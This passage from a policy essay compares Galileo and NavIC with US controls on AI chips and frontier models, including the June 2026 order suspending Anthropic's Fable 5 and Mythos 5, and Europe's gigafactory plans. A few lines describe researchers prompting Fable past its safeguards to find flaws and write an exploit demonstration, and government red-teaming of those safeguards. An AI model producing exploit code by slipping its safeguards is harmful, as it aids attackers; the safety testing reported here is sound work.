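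The encrypted government service, the part of Galileo most closely connected with the fear of a cut-off, is further behind. In July 2026, *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (Mitchell, 2026) described it as approaching initial operating capability, almost ten years after the open service began. The delay may have technical causes, since the service needs secure receivers and a way to distribute keys to many governments. But governments that expected to lose GPS soon would presumably have treated the service as more urgent.

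Galileo meets the test of indigenous capability better than CII's computers did. People use it, and the United States cannot turn it off or withhold the designs. It has now outlasted selective availability by 26 years. But Europe has not been independent at every stage. Galileo satellites have launched on four kinds of rocket, including the Falcon 9, made by the American company SpaceX. Satellites wear out and have to be replaced, so Galileo will last only as long as Europe can get launches.

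Galileo's continued reliance on public money is not a sign of failure, because it is a free public service that the EU funds much as the US government funds GPS. Whether Europe keeps paying for it matters more. In October 2026 ESA ordered four more second-generation satellites, bringing the total to 16, according to ESA (2026).

Galileo also comes close to resentment in the sense used here. Europeans agreed to spend heavily on a system that the United States could not cut off, although they could have kept using GPS for free. But the United States had never cut them off, so their distrust was about what it might do. They also expected jobs and technology for their money, so it is hard to say how much they would have paid for independence alone.

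### The Kargil story and NavIC

India has a regional navigation system, NavIC. In mid-1999, Indian forces were fighting Pakistani forces in the mountains around Kargil, in Kashmir. According to ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026), the United States denied India GPS access that would have revealed the locations of the Pakistani army, and this led India to build its own system.

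The evidence for this is poor. Lele (2016), an Indian defence analyst and retired air force officer, wrote that there was no public official information about such a denial, only a few references in the media. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces the story to Indian newspaper articles from 2014 and 2016, at least fifteen years after the war.

The story also makes little technical sense as usually told. A GPS receiver calculates only its own position, so even unlimited access to GPS would not have shown India where Pakistani soldiers were. The United States could not have used selective availability against India alone, because it blurred the civilian signal for everyone, and Indian soldiers with civilian receivers could still get that signal. Local jamming was possible in principle, but it would have affected Pakistani receivers too, and neither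 Lele nor the newspaper accounts mention any.

India may instead have asked for the encrypted military signal, which Washington shared with NATO forces and a few others, or for satellite photographs of Pakistani positions. Either request would have been sensible in a war, and a refusal would not have been surprising, because India was not an American ally. Journalists could later have reported the refusal as a denial of "GPS". This is a guess, and confirming it would require records of the request.

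The timing also gives the story little support. Lele dates the start of development to around 2010, and the first satellite went up in July 2013. Some planning must have come earlier, but one might expect a government badly shaken by a refusal in 1999 to have moved faster. Even without an incident at Kargil, India had good reason to want its own system, because its forces depended on signals that foreign militaries controlled.

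NavIC's later record shows that launching satellites does not guarantee a working navigation system. India completed the planned constellation of seven satellites in 2016, and the prime minister, Narendra Modi, said "now we are self-reliant". That same year, the atomic clocks on the first satellite failed. They came from Switzerland, as did those that malfunctioned on some Galileo satellites. A replacement satellite was lost in 2017 when its heat shield did not separate, and another failed to reach its orbit in 2025.

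NavIC also had problems on the ground. The Space Review describes satellites that sat idle for some years because India had not planned the ground network needed to make their signals useful to ordinary people. It also criticises India's space agency, ISRO, for neglecting receivers. NavIC had trouble reaching users, while Galileo reached billions through phones that already received GPS.

In March 2026 the clock on another satellite stopped, leaving three working. A receiver needs four, so NavIC could not provide a position on its own for most of the year. *ISRO Scripts Space Success!* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that ISRO launched a new satellite at the end of October and that it entered service by 4 December. That brought the number back to four, so one more failure would again leave NavIC unable to provide a position on its own.

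India had been more successful with the PARAM supercomputer than with satellite navigation, partly because a country that can design one computer can build more, while a navigation system stops working unless its satellites are regularly replaced. India now makes its own atomic clocks, so it no longer depends on foreign suppliers for them. But after the clock failure in March 2026, Lele told ThePrint that India's armed forces still relied on GPS and GLONASS.

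## How allies can be refused AI chips and frontier models

Most American allies now import AI chips and also use frontier models over the internet. A country that imports chips is in much the same position as the French laboratories that received their 6600 in 1967. A country that uses a model over the internet is more like a GPS user, because the supplier can end the service within hours.

Allies can be refused access at four points: when they import chips, when they rent computing in a data centre, when they use a model over the internet, and when they seek a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. The US government's legal control is firmest over chips. The companies that make the models usually decide who may use them, but in June 2026 the government overruled one company in a single evening.

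### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that now issues export licences, rates AI chips by their total processing performance (TPP). The measure does for these chips what MTOPS did for supercomputers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number being multiplied.

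Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, can do about 494.7 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This gives it a TPP of 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts half as much, so the rating stays the same. Under rules from October 2023, a data-centre chip fell into the most restricted category if its TPP was 4,800 or more, a threshold less than a third of the H100's rating. A second measure divides the TPP by the chip's area, so that a manufacturer cannot avoid the restrictions by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

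Like MTOPS, TPP leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for data. Nvidia's H20, designed to stay under the limits for China, has a TPP of only about 2,370. But it reads from memory faster than the H100, which makes it much better at running trained models than its TPP alone would indicate.

### The AI Diffusion rule

Until 2025, the United States required licences mainly for AI chips going to China or to places from which they might reach China. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department replaced this with a worldwide system, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion rule), which sorted countries into three tiers.

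The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Buyers there could import chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo made up the third tier and could expect to be refused. Nearly all other countries were in the second tier, where imports were capped.

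Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were outside the first tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. So were 19 of NATO's 32 members: all of those countries except Austria, Cyprus and Malta, which are not in NATO, plus Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey. Portugal, Iceland and Luxembourg had helped found the alliance in 1949. Ireland was in the first tier, although it has never joined NATO.

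The ceilings for the second tier look abstract in TPP, but dividing by 15,830 turns them into H100s.

| Who the limit applied to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in a year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One specially approved company in a country, by the end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

Small purchases did not count towards the country's limit, and a government could double the limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. Even so, 50,000 chips over three years was not many for a country that wanted to train its own frontier models. The American company xAI opened one data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 chips.

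Large American cloud companies had an easier route, because a company based in the first tier could apply for a general approval to build in second-tier countries without using up those countries' allowances. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its computing in the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. Microsoft would therefore have found it easier than a Polish company to build a large data centre in Warsaw.

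Allied governments protested at once. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy the chips without limits. Poland's government also objected. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that the rule split western Europe from much of the east. This was especially awkward in a single market, where a German company can normally send equipment to a Polish one without permission.

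BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025, 120 days, to comply. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). It is hard to say how much the allies contributed to this decision. Mondaq describes considerable pushback from allied governments, but also from American AI companies, which had more influence in Washington and wanted to sell more chips. Trump was also unlikely to feel attached to a rule that Biden had issued in his last week in office.

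The ceilings never stopped a shipment, so they provide no evidence of what a European country would do if it ran out of chips. But Poland and Portugal learned from them that being in NATO did not guarantee the same treatment as France.

### The rules of November 2026

The promised replacement took eighteen months, and BIS issued it in November 2026. Until then, Baker McKenzie explained, the old text stayed in the regulations, but officials had orders to ignore it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule, so BIS apparently did not decide the policy, though it issues the licences.

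Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule removed most of the Diffusion rule, including the tiers, and restored the earlier licence requirements for China and other countries that Washington considered risky. It also extended those requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters can still import chips into these five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

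Poland and Portugal can therefore once again buy AI chips on the same terms as France. Thailand cannot, although it is a treaty ally, and neither can Brazil, which the United States classes as a major non-NATO ally. In both cases the purpose is to control resale, as it was under CoCom, and an honest Thai buyer should eventually get a licence. But a Thai data centre that waits several months for one will lose customers to an American data centre that does not have to wait.

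The United States also still claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. In 1970 Washington could block ICL's sale of computers to Serpukhov because the computers contained American parts. Today Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, but they use American designs, software and tools, so a similar claim covers nearly all of those chips.

### Rented computing

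A company without chips can rent them by sending its data to a cloud company's data centre, which runs the calculations and returns the results. Since no chip crosses a border, the cloud company, rather than a government, has usually decided whom to serve.

The November rule limits this for Chinese customers. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit applies to the combined total across an operator's linked data centres, so the operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several buildings. It also applies if a data centre's use changes later. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until January 2027, so the figures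 may change.

This doesn't stop a French or German company from renting as much computing as it wants. But a data centre operator in Frankfurt that wants to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company now has to consider whether it needs American permission, even if German law allows the deal. The United States is again asking companies in allied countries to enforce its embargo against a third country.

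European customers are vulnerable because most data centres are not European. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, estimated that Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Washington could restrict allies' rental of data-centre capacity mostly by giving orders to American companies.

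### A company chooses its users

The first frontier model that allies wanted but could not have was withheld by its maker, the San Francisco company Anthropic. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and decided that it was too dangerous for general release. Through its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave the model to organisations that would use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

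Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all based in the United States. Most were large technology companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, or security specialists, such as CrowdStrike. JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations also received the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

No American law stopped Anthropic from including a German bank or the French cybersecurity agency. A European organisation that wanted the model had to persuade Anthropic, and it could not appeal to the Commerce Department if it failed. With the 6600, Control Data was eager to sell, but the American government refused.

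At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reason was security. Another, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, was that officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, thought Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Government agencies such as the National Security Agency were already using Mythos and presumably did not want to share it with too many others.

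An Anthropic spokesperson denied the shortage, saying "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). But the officials had some grounds for concern. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic had tightened its limits for paying users at busy times in March, and by May had agreed to rent capacity from its competitor xAI for $1.25 billion a month. Seventy organisations would have been a small part of that load, so both sides may have been partly right.

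The White House had only expressed an opinion, but the expansion did not go ahead until 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it followed several weeks of collaboration with partners, including the government. By then it covered about 150 new organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed. The Free Press Journal reports that they were in more than 15 countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were also included.

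Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose failure could harm more than 100 million people, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It didn't publish their names, and banking was not among the new fields it listed, so it is unclear how many allied banks took part. This standard favoured big suppliers. Estonia's electricity grid, which serves fewer than 1.5 million people, would be unlikely to qualify by itself, however serious the threat to Estonia from hackers.

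European institutions therefore got the model about two months after American ones. AI Frontiers partly blames European leaders, who could have negotiated for guaranteed early access but did not.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes one version, Claude Fable 5, as Anthropic's first Mythos-level model for general use, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was for organisations that already had the Preview. For three days an ordinary customer in Lisbon had almost the same access as a customer in New York.

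Anthropic received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off every foreign national from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) identifies the Commerce Department as the source of the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

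Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. It covered foreigners in the United States because American law treats showing them controlled technology as an export to their own countries. It also covered automatic use, such as when a company's software sends a foreign employee's question to the model in the background.

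The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, so it had good reason to play down the danger. But if these tests are even roughly right, the order denied foreigners little that they could not get elsewhere.

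Some organisations kept access to the older Preview, including two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA, which had reportedly joined ten days before, lost access. As Anthropic described it, the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so ENISA may have been using Mythos 5 by then, or Anthropic may have excluded foreign partners from the Preview as a precaution.

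### Whether this was a refusal to allies

European politicians quickly called the order a "kill switch". Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that it was not a deliberate one aimed at Europe or any other ally, and the facts mostly support him. The order treated France and China alike, whereas NSAM 294 was written about France. It also shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers, which a policy against Europe would not have required. According to AI Frontiers, it is plausible that Washington wanted to stop Fable for everyone, Americans included, and used export law because it was the quickest tool available.

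But within a week Britain asked for an exemption, and DW reports that Washington rejected the request. Whatever officials had intended on 12 June, this was a full denial, because they now knew the order was keeping the model from an ally that had helped to test it. The European Commission was more cautious than Britain and, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), objected mainly to possible discrimination.

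On 26 June the government then began to treat American and foreign organisations differently. It let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, all of them in the United States, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later the government lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have Mythos 5.

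The first version of the order could not have lasted long. As AI Frontiers argues, Anthropic needs its foreign staff to develop new models, so keeping them out would have come close to ordering the company to stop that work. The arrangement of 26 June, by contrast, reserved the most capable version for American organisations but did little harm to American industry, so Washington could keep something like it in place for much longer.

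The practical harm to allies in June was small. They lost Fable three days after getting it, were without it for less than three weeks, and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or older Claude models instead. IAPP quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, as saying that British hospitals were piloting the model when they lost access, though any such pilot must have been very new.

Europe had already had a similar scare in 2025, when Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email account after President Trump sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself and that only the sanctioned official had been disconnected. Microsoft and Anthropic both blamed a legal order and cut off as much access as they thought they had to, but Anthropic cut off everyone while Microsoft cut off only Khan.

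### The terms on which Fable returned

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about the company's commitments. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could bring back the restrictions on its models if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Allied governments had no part in this agreement, although it affects when their citizens will receive the next model.

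Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to Fable and blocks suspicious ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it blocks more harmless programming requests than before. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

These classifiers enforce end-use conditions in a way that was impossible in 1966. American officials could not tell what the French civil 6600 was calculating, so they had to rely on a promise. Anthropic can check every request automatically, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The supplier therefore needs to trust the buyer much less, which should make it easier to sell a dangerous product to allies, although an allied government has to let an American company store its questions during that time.

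The law is less strict than the events of June suggest. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system and expressly rejected compulsory licensing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government such a model up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it, and to work with officials to select those partners. But other companies will have noticed that the Commerce Department issued its compulsory order to Anthropic only ten days after Trump signed the order creating the voluntary system.

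OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". For a customer in Tokyo, a request that the company always grants is hard to distinguish from an order. But OpenAI could have refused the request, and a future company might refuse a similar one.

Anthropic has kept the two-part release since then. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 30 November it offered Mythos 5.2 to approved American public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud built for American government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*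 (2026). Allied governments can't simply sign up for that service. So in late 2026 an ordinary European company can buy nearly the best model on the same day as an American company, but a European cyber agency that wants the version without the safeguards needs Anthropic's approval and probably the US government's goodwill.

### Models that only evaluators have seen

Some allies see a model before the public does. In the weeks before Fable's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the US government and private groups to attack the model's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on it. The institute takes part because the companies invite it. Its work did not protect Britain on 12 June, because the order, read literally, also covered the institute's British staff.

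Companies also keep some models internal, at least for a while. Mythos Preview was internal until Anthropic announced it, and allies cannot request a model they do not know exists. On 30 June Anthropic promised designated American agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. It made no similar promise to an allied government. The American government will therefore usually know about new models before the British or French government does, and can form a view about exporting them before an ally requests access.

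### Delays that begin in Europe

European regulators have kept models from Europeans too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it made changes. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new image-processing model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable European rules. Meta's account is harder to accept than OpenAI's, because no authority had forbidden the release and the company was campaigning for looser rules.

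One way to tell such delays from a denial is to ask who could have ended them. The Italian authority could restore ChatGPT by accepting OpenAI's changes, and the EU could change its rules if it wanted Meta's model enough. But no European law or official could have brought Fable back in June 2026. Europeans who get a model late may not notice the difference, and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic have reasons to obscure it.

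### Holding the weights

A government that held a model's weights, and enough chips to run them, could keep using the model even if the developer or the US government later decided to cut off access. Developers of the leading closed models do not normally sell their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Fable through their clouds, but when Anthropic had to withdraw the model in June, it became unavailable there too. Hosting it in a European data centre would not have preserved access while an American company controlled the software.

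The Diffusion rule would have added a government licence for model weights, alongside its controls on chips, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The weight controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies from the first tier were exempt. The government never enforced these controls either, and the rule of November 2026 deleted them. Commerce therefore has no general licence requirement for model weights at present, though the June order suggests that it could impose one on a particular model overnight.

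The Diffusion rule had exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because governments cannot use licences to recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. AI Frontiers puts the best open-weight models only months behind the leading American models. An allied government can download one today and keep it permanently, but it will probably need American chips to run it.

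## How allies are responding to dependence on American AI

When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, many allied governments already had programmes to reduce their dependence on American AI. Some were building data centres or backing domestic models. Others were negotiating for assured access, and any of them could download an open-weight model and keep it. These strategies overlap, because domestic and downloaded models still need chips, and allied governments buy nearly all their chips from American companies.

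### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's largest programme is for AI gigafactories, data centres big enough to train frontier models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU already funds 19 smaller AI factories alongside its supercomputers. The fastest of those supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU, and runs on Nvidia processors.

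On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid for up to seven gigafactories. It hopes for about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the terms for projects of two sizes:

| | Smaller projects | Larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money for each, first phase | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
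| EU money for each, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Processors when complete, compared with Europe's best AI factory | at least 3 times as many | at least 4 times as many |

Agence Europe reports that a larger project needs at least 100,000 processors, including 40,000 in the first phase. This implies that Europe's best AI factory has about 25,000 and that a smaller project would need about 75,000.

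If all seven projects received the maximum, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Member states must at least match this, which gives the Commission's total of €10 billion. But only the first €1 billion is committed. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, points out that the other €4 billion depends on the EU's post-2027 budget, which governments have not yet adopted.

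The EU hasn't spent the committed money either. It will buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, but will not pay for construction. Winners have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start work, so even a group that signs early in 2027 may not receive its first payment until the second half of 2028. The EU also limits its purchases to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To collect the full €1 billion, a larger project would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment, more than the €4 billion to €5 billion that the Commission gives as the minimum for a whole gigafactory.

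Companies were keen at first, and an early call for ideas on AI gigafactories drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The formal tender has gone more slowly. In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of failure, because bidders for large contracts usually submit at the last moment and still had three weeks left.

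The next delay came on 5 November, when the organisers moved the deadline for the smaller projects to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to complete their budgets and commit money. So governments were holding up the programme at least as much as companies were. On 16 November five firms, including Nokia and the Swedish telecoms company Telia, announced a bid for a gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that they had not yet chosen the Swedish site.

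### Whether American refusals prompted the programme

European plans for cloud computing and AI mostly predate the refusal of June 2026. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended a European law on the subject in 2024. In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called a European AI "essential for our future independence". The regulation allowing public support for gigafactories dates from the beginning of 2026, and the Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June, nine days before the American order. The refusal strengthened a case that officials were already making, as had happened with Plan Calcul.

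The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 came early enough to have influenced the gigafactories, but the list of countries that joined gives no support to the idea that the rule drove them to do so. It would have put ceilings on chip imports for 17 of the EU's 27 members. Ten of those 17 have signed the agreement to buy computing time together, a smaller share than the eight of ten that faced no ceiling. Many of the 17 are small and have less money, which may have kept some from signing, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect.

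European officials usually give economic and strategic reasons together. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called large-scale computing "a strategic necessity for Europe", as Euronext reported when the tender opened. Her statement is consistent with worry about American orders, but also with only wanting Europe to have a share of a growing industry.

### Mistral

The Paris company Mistral, founded in 2023, is Europe's leading developer of general-purpose models. In September 2026 Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung, from South Korea, led the investment, and the co-leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* as the European Commission's. Luxembourg and the French public investment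 bank Bpifrance also took part, so some of the €3 billion is public money, but Mistral did not publish a breakdown. Nvidia, which supplies Mistral's chips, is also a shareholder.

In October Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, which it trained from scratch in its own European data centres. It used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number at 4,000 and the training time at about two months. In principle, a gigafactory with 100,000 of the same processors could do as much work in a little over two days.

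On the day it launched Large 4, Mistral claimed that the model significantly outperformed any other open-weight model developed in the United States or Europe. The first independent results gave this claim some support. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, scored Large 4 at 38. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, although open models from four Chinese developers scored higher.

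On 27 October Artificial Analysis revised the index, so that 60 percent of the tests now use private questions or secret answers. Large 4 fell to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), which summarises a report by the French site ActuIA. The gap between them grew from 20 points to 33. Large 4 was now only level with an open model from the American company Meta, which undermines Mistral's claim. The new scores are probably the better guide, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data and raise its score without making it more useful.

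Mistral says it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the bank HSBC. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. A European company that chose Large 4 because of that worry, knowing that Claude was better, would show resentment in the sense used here. But a sales pitch shows only what Mistral thinks its customers fear. Some buyers mainly want to keep their data on their own computers, which a bank might want even if it trusted the US government completely.

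### The gigafactories beside Plan Calcul

The gigafactories are a more natural comparison with Plan Calcul than Mistral is, because governments started both programmes. The table compares the gigafactories with CII, the company at the centre of the French plan.

| | CII | Gigafactories, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money compared with the leaders' spending | 269 million francs in 1974, about 6 percent of IBM's research budget | Up to €10 billion over several years, less than 2 percent of what American technology giants spend |
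| Share of the home market | 12 percent of installed computers, 23 percent of deliveries in 1973 | None yet |
| Public purchases | 80 to 90 percent of customers at first, half by 1974 | About a third of the planned investment |
| American components | Licensed computer designs, then disks | Nearly all the main processors |

The 6 percent assumes that IBM spent roughly $900 million on research and development in 1974. For the gigafactories, the best available comparison is with spending on AI infrastructure, because training a model consists largely of running expensive chips. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* puts American companies' spending at about 20 times the whole European programme, or €600 billion. The two percentages therefore measure different things, but Europe would have to more than triple its public funding to reach even 6 percent of the American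 spending, the modest share that France's subsidy represented against IBM's research budget.

Europe is taking a smaller commercial risk than France did. A gigafactory will offer the same Nvidia or AMD processors as an American cloud company, so customers will give up less by moving to it than French customers did by leaving IBM for CII. The public will also pay only for computing it receives. This payment arrangement is closer to the terms of the 1976 merger, when the French state guaranteed CII-Honeywell Bull a volume of orders, than to the original French plan.

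The lower risk comes with a more limited aim. Running a data centre full of imported processors mainly teaches a company how to run data centres, whereas CII learned to make good disks and respectable computers. A few bidders want to go further. One of them, the ÆTHER consortium, plans to include chips from two European companies, Axelera and SiPearl, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026). SiPearl has so far won only a small role in the Alice Recoque supercomputer.

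### What public bodies may buy

The Cloud and AI Development Act would use government purchases to reduce dependence on foreign clouds. It sets out four levels of assurance for cloud services, and public bodies would assess the risks of a service before choosing one. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), says the act responds to American firms' dominance of almost every major layer of software in Europe. It also says Washington has increased pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules.

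The American technology industry objects to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, sets out the position of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group based in Washington. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso of Open Future in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the Act would probably leave the market as it is because it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a problem of information security.

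Irion and Warso have the stronger argument if their reading of the text is right. A public body that looks only at security could well conclude that an American cloud is safer than a small European one, since Microsoft and Google spend heavily on keeping hackers out. But their security teams can do nothing about an American export order, and an assessment would not change many purchases unless it treated such an order as a risk in itself. Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal. In November some lawmakers were pushing for less dependence on foreign providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

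There is a similar tension in the tender for gigafactories, which are meant to reduce Europe's dependence on large foreign cloud companies such as Microsoft. European law already allows officials to restrict or exclude foreign companies from the consortia on grounds of security or autonomy. In March the lobby group EAIF (2026) urged them to apply this power rigorously and to check every bid for dependence on the large foreign cloud companies. Officials kept control over who runs a gigafactory, but according to Open Future the terms let those same cloud companies become its main early customers. The services they sell from the site may even be exempt from its sovereignty conditions.

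### Agreements on access

Europe has also tried to secure American chips by agreement. In a trade deal with the Trump administration in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion worth of them. Bermingham reports in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* that it also agreed to security standards that would prevent "technology leakage to destinations of concern". This is the clearest European act of compliance so far, because the EU promised on record to help enforce American policy towards China. But the promise would have little effect unless European governments wrote and enforced rules to carry it out.

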